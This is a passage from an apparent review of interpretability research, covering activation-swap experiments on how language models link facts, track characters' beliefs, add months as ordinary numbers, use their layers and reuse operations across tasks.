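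Copying activations from a late layer back into an earlier one can improve a model's answers to multi-hop questions, which require it to link several facts. One explanation is that the model found the linking fact too late and had too few layers left to look up the next one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes instead that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers pick out the answer, so the copying helps by strengthening the early recall. Both explanations predict the improvement, so we can't use it to decide between them.

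*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines how models learn to combine facts during training. A model might represent Iraq differently as the location of a landmark than as the country whose capital is Baghdad. The experiment replaced the layer 5 activation for a linking entity with an activation for the same entity from a different fact. Swaps from familiar contexts began to work earlier in training than other swaps. The paper concludes that models learn to combine facts in new ways as their representations of the same entity gradually become more alike.

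### Keeping track of beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tested a more detailed algorithm in Llama-3-70B. They wrote short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes is in a particular container. The hypothesised algorithm is:

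1. Mark each character, container and drink as first or second in the story.
2. Store the markers for the character and container alongside the drink that goes with them.
3. When the question names a character and a container, copy their markers to the final token. Use them to find the matching drink and retrieve that drink's marker.
4. Use the drink's marker to retrieve its name.

The researchers call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks because the model attends from a later token back to an earlier one to fetch information. It would be simpler to carry the drink's name straight to the end.

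To test the last step, they asked what Carla believes is in the cup, to which the answer is coffee. In the source story, Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so the answer is tea. They then swapped the activations at the final token:

| What the final token stores | Predicted answer | Layers where the model gave this answer |
|---|---|---|
| The marker "first drink" | Beer | 34 to 52 |
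| The name of the drink | Tea | After 56 |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both the original question and the source, so the model giving that answer is strong evidence for the markers. The model seems to store only the drink's place in the order until around layer 52, then fetch its name over the next few layers.

For step 2, the source story had the same two sentences in the opposite order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the activation at "beer" with the activation at "beer" in the source story, and did the same for "coffee". This changed the answer from coffee to beer, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. The order markers differ between the two stories, but Bob has the beer in both, so the answer would have stayed the same if the model linked drinks to characters by name.

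The model needs another step when the story says that one character can see the other. The researchers took a story that says Bob can't see Carla, so his belief about her cup should be "unknown", and inserted activations from a version in which he can see her. Replacing the activations at the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, only replacing both together worked. This fits another lookback, in which the two places have to store matching markers.

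Each test used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. Because the examples had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what the visibility lookback retrieves. When neither character sees the other and the question is about a character's own drink, the algorithm only looks up who did what. The researchers understand least how the model takes account of what a character has seen, which is the part of the algorithm that most clearly concerns belief.

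### Adding months as ordinary numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Language models represent months in a circle, with December next to January, so the model could instead have gone halfway round the circle, much as some small networks do when trained on modular addition.

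They first used DAS at the final token, where they could replace the starting month or the number of months to add with over 95% accuracy until just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and they could replace the answer instead. The same happened for weekdays and hours. This shows where the model combines the two numbers, but we would expect the same pattern under either algorithm.

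The decisive test swapped activations from the month question into an ordinary sum, such as 3 + 4 =. If the model had already worked out February, the result should be a month or perhaps 2, but if it had added the numbers, the result should be 14. In over 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100, as in 114. The swap never made a month more likely. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 have the same answer, March, but swapping in their activations gave different numbers.

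Swapping in the other direction also worked. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer "February" to a question about months, roughly as reliably as it normally answers such questions. The swap succeeded at least 40% of the time for each of the three kinds of question.

This also explains some of the model's mistakes. When it wrongly answered questions such as what month comes twenty months after October, swapping its activations into a sum still produced the right total (here 30) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

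The circle was a poor guide to the algorithm. Probes found it at the starting month's token in every layer, but couldn't reliably find it at the final token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had added the numbers.

Feucht and colleagues also found that the model represents the sum as positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, so 4 and 14 are in the same place on it, and the circle with period 2 separates odd from even. Just 28 units in the MLP, 0.2% of the total, do most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others reduced it only to 86%.

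Feucht and colleagues changed the model's answers about months by moving activations around circles they had found using only ordinary sums. But they had to make the circles ten times their usual size, so the resulting activations may be ones the model never produces on its own. The swaps between tasks are better evidence because they use activations from real prompts. The study covers only addition in one model, and it doesn't explain how the model converts 14 to February.

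### Whether later layers take further steps

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that Llama 3.1 70B uses later layers for longer problems. Longer problems should use later layers if a model works through them one step at a time, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

In one study, researchers skipped one layer at a time on maths problems and measured how much this changed what the later layers did. Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects, while skipping one in the second half changed the prediction of the current token but had little effect on other layers and almost none on later tokens. The logit lens showed that the model's top predictions approached its final ones from about the middle layer onwards. The researchers conclude that the second half mostly refines a prediction rather than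 computing results for later use.

The average depth of the model's computation, weighted towards layers with larger effects, didn't rise with the difficulty of a maths problem or the number of facts a question required the model to link. In examples of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B used all the numbers until about the middle layer, including those it needed only for later steps.

Larger models also seem to spread similar calculations over more layers. When Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, the best matches came from layers at the same relative depth.

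These results seem to conflict with the evidence for intermediate steps, because some of those steps happen late. Llama-3.1-8B converts sums into months after layer 18 of 32, and Llama-3-70B retrieves the name of the drink at around layers 52 to 56 of 80. Neither step just refines an answer the model already has.

But a model that always takes the same few steps at the same layers would not use more depth on average for harder problems. The findings of Csordás and colleagues therefore count against the idea that these models add steps as a problem gets longer, but are consistent with a short, fixed series of steps. Their samples were also small, with ten problems for most experiments and twenty for each level of difficulty, so the experiments could have missed steps that a model takes only occasionally.

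The limitation may come from how these models were trained, since small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on maths did use later layers for later steps. Newer models solve much harder problems without writing out the steps, and they may use their layers differently.

### Operations that work in more than one task

The swaps between months and ordinary sums suggest that a model can use the same operation in several tasks. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen and colleagues looked for such operations directly. They gave Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B tables of people and asked for one fact about one person. They hypothesized that the model first selects a person and then loads the requested fact.

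Suppose the source prompt asks for Alice's job, which is doctor, and the base prompt has a different table and asks for Bob's city. Researchers copied the activations that should encode whom to look up from the source prompt into the base prompt. If these activations contain the answer, the model should say "doctor". If they contain both the person and the kind of fact, it should give Alice's job in the base table, which is lawyer. If they contain only the person, it should give Alice's city in the base table, which is Lima. Qwen and Gemma gave this last kind of answer every time, and Llama gave it 83% of the time.

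The activations contain more than a name. When a table had two people with the same name, the activations identified the right one 91% of the time in Qwen and 96% in Gemma, whereas the name alone would have been right only half the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the directions they had found worked only through a hidden route, one that the model doesn't normally use, when loading a fact, adding two numbers and comparing two quantities. In Qwen and Gemma, swapping only those directions produced the source's answer 89% to 99% of the time. Swapping everything except those directions did so at most 0.6% of the time. If the directions had worked only through a hidden route, the second swap should still have produced the source's answer.

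They then connected the three operations for a new task, in which the model had to load a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the result with a limit. Qwen got 33% of these questions right when it answered directly, 81% when the researchers passed the intermediate results from one operation to the next as activations, and 100% when it wrote out its reasoning. Feeding in the reading from a different sensor changed the final answer as expected 99% of the time.

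The researchers' software ran each operation separately and translated its result into a form that the next one could use. When they passed on the raw activations instead, every connection failed. The model therefore contains operations that people can join, but this doesn't show that it joins them itself, and its low score on direct answers suggests that it often can't.

Finding different components at work in two cases doesn't prove that a model uses two algorithms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given A B C D and later A B C, the model has to continue with D. They searched automatically for the connections that matter for this task, using tokens of different frequencies, and found 75 circuits.

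Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but the connections found for one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core was enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency found different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to use two distinct rules, and the tests distinguished the two. They point out that their method could still miss differences inside a component.

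### Model sizes and tasks

These intervention studies tested networks ranging from BERT to Llama-3.1-405B, a 2024 model on which Prakash and colleagues also tested the lookback algorithm. Most of the detailed results come from models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. None of the studies covers the strongest models of 2026. Developers keep the weights of those models private, so outside researchers can't normally record or change the models' activations.

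The tasks studied vary less than the model sizes. Most prompts follow a fixed template and ask for a word or a number, and researchers often keep only the questions that the model gets right. These choices make a swap easier to interpret, but they leave out most of what people use language models for, such as writing a program or a long proof. They also leave out many failures, although the month study shows how informative failures can be.

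Extending this work to complete accounts of large models has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from seeking full explanations of neural networks towards more practical safety work.
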